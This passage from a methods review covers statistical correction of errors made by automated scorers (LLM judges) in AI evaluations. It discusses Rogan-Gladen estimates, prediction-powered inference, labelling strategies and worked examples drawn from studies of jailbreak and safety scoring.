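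Lee and colleagues work out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate beats hand-labelling the same number of random runs and ignoring the scorer. If the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% at a true rate of 50%, and about 95% at a true rate of 5.9%, even with unlimited scored runs. None of the seven scorers they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough, though one was on an easier test.

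For rare behaviours, careful selection of which runs to label can help more than the choice of formula. With the error rates in the table's example, labelling all 20 flagged runs and 60 random unflagged ones would give a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, provided the researcher weights the two groups by their true sizes. If none of the 60 is bad, the upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged runs that are bad is still 4.9%.

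*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) corrects only for false alarms, by multiplying each flagged rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. On one set of prompts, this share was 55%, with an interval of 43% to 68%. The study applies the same factor to all 150 models because a separate factor for each would rest on only 20 to 24 items. But a smaller share of a safer model's flags are real cases, so a common factor tends to leave that model's rate too high.

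### How uncorrected scores create false differences

A scorer can agree well with people and still produce a false difference between two conditions. Suppose a behaviour never occurs under either of two prompts, but the scorer flags 5% of runs under a baseline prompt and 10% under a deadline prompt. The scorer is right on at least 90% of runs under each prompt, yet with 1,000 runs per prompt the difference would be more than four standard errors, and more runs would make the false result look more certain.

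Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the scorers were biased and there was no true difference. For 0/1 outcomes, one setting still gave about 37% false positives, instead of 5%, when agreement was κ = 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the risk of a false positive was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". These rates depend on the biases he built in, and without bias, false positives stayed near 5%.

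He also found the problem in a real dataset of 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average score agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 30 essays per topic (κ = 0.66). A test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of 300 random draws of 30 essays per topic.

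Correction can make a comparison between two models worse if the scorer's errors differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 717 biology questions with known answers. A random third of the questions formed the labelled set, and the rest formed the test set. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap draws resampled the two sets separately, keeping both models' answers to a question together.

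| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference on the test questions | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The scorer's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, mainly because it rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Using Qwen's labels for both models divides the false difference by 0.38, which makes it about 2.6 times as large. The tuned method gets the sign of the difference right, but its interval doesn't contain the true value. Fiedler split the questions only once, so an unlucky set of labels could explain this error.

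### The fewest labels that can be used

Arawjo advises at least 30 random labels per condition, and his software's minimum of 15 items applies to labels too. To show what the scorer adds, he uses a formula for the effective number of labels:

m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)),

where m is the number of labels, N is the total number of runs, including the labelled ones, and ρ is the correlation between the scorer's results and the human labels. In the example with 80 random labels, ρ² is 0.36 and N is 280, so the labels are worth about 108. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a scorer below 0.2 not worth using.

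These minimums are too low for rare behaviours. At a true rate of 5.9%, a random sample of 15 labelled runs contains no bad runs 40% of the time, and a sample of 30 contains none 16% of the time. A sample with no bad runs provides no information about the scorer's sensitivity.

Perfect agreement between the scorer and a small labelled set is also misleading, because the formulas then treat the scorer as if it made no mistakes. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled runs per condition, one false alarm and one miss. He also warns against adjusting the scorer's prompt on runs that are later used as the labelled set, since the scorer would then make fewer mistakes on them than on new runs.

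### When the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled runs to be chosen at random. In the original set of 40 bad and 40 good runs, the scorer flagged 38, so its average error is −2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this would raise the estimate from 10% to 12.5%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 5.9%. Rogan-Gladen works even if the labelled set has a different share of bad runs from the experiment, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a rival method but confirms this advantage. When its labelled set contained 30% or 70% positive cases, against about 51% in the test data, the rival method was off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

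Both methods give wrong estimates if the researcher uses the scorer's verdict to choose which runs to label and doesn't reweight the results. If people labelled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs from the original example, the apparent sensitivity would be about 99% and the apparent specificity 68%, instead of 90% and 95%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) balanced 400 of its 600 labelled examples in this way. Labellers should also not see the scorer's verdict, because it can influence their own. They did see it in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*

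No formula can correct for a scorer that behaves differently on new data than on the labelled set. If the scorer's specificity on the 200 runs were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall from 5.9% to zero. Such shifts are realistic, since the scorer in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of successful attacks on biology topics but 11.4% on cyber topics. A labelled set with a different mix of topics would therefore give the wrong sensitivity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that researchers usually validate safety scorers on data unlike the attacks they later score, and that some attacks may appear to succeed only because they trigger false alarms. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) borrowed error rates from a separate set of 288 labels and obtained an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points for a difference. It notes that more labels would narrow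 the interval but would not test whether the error rates carry over.

The human labels can be wrong too. When two safety experts labelled 270 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), they agreed with κ = 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule, and the variance formula leaves out any remaining disagreement. In the original example, if a second reader decided that one of the two flagged "good" runs was bad, the corrected rate would rise from 5.9% to 8.5%.
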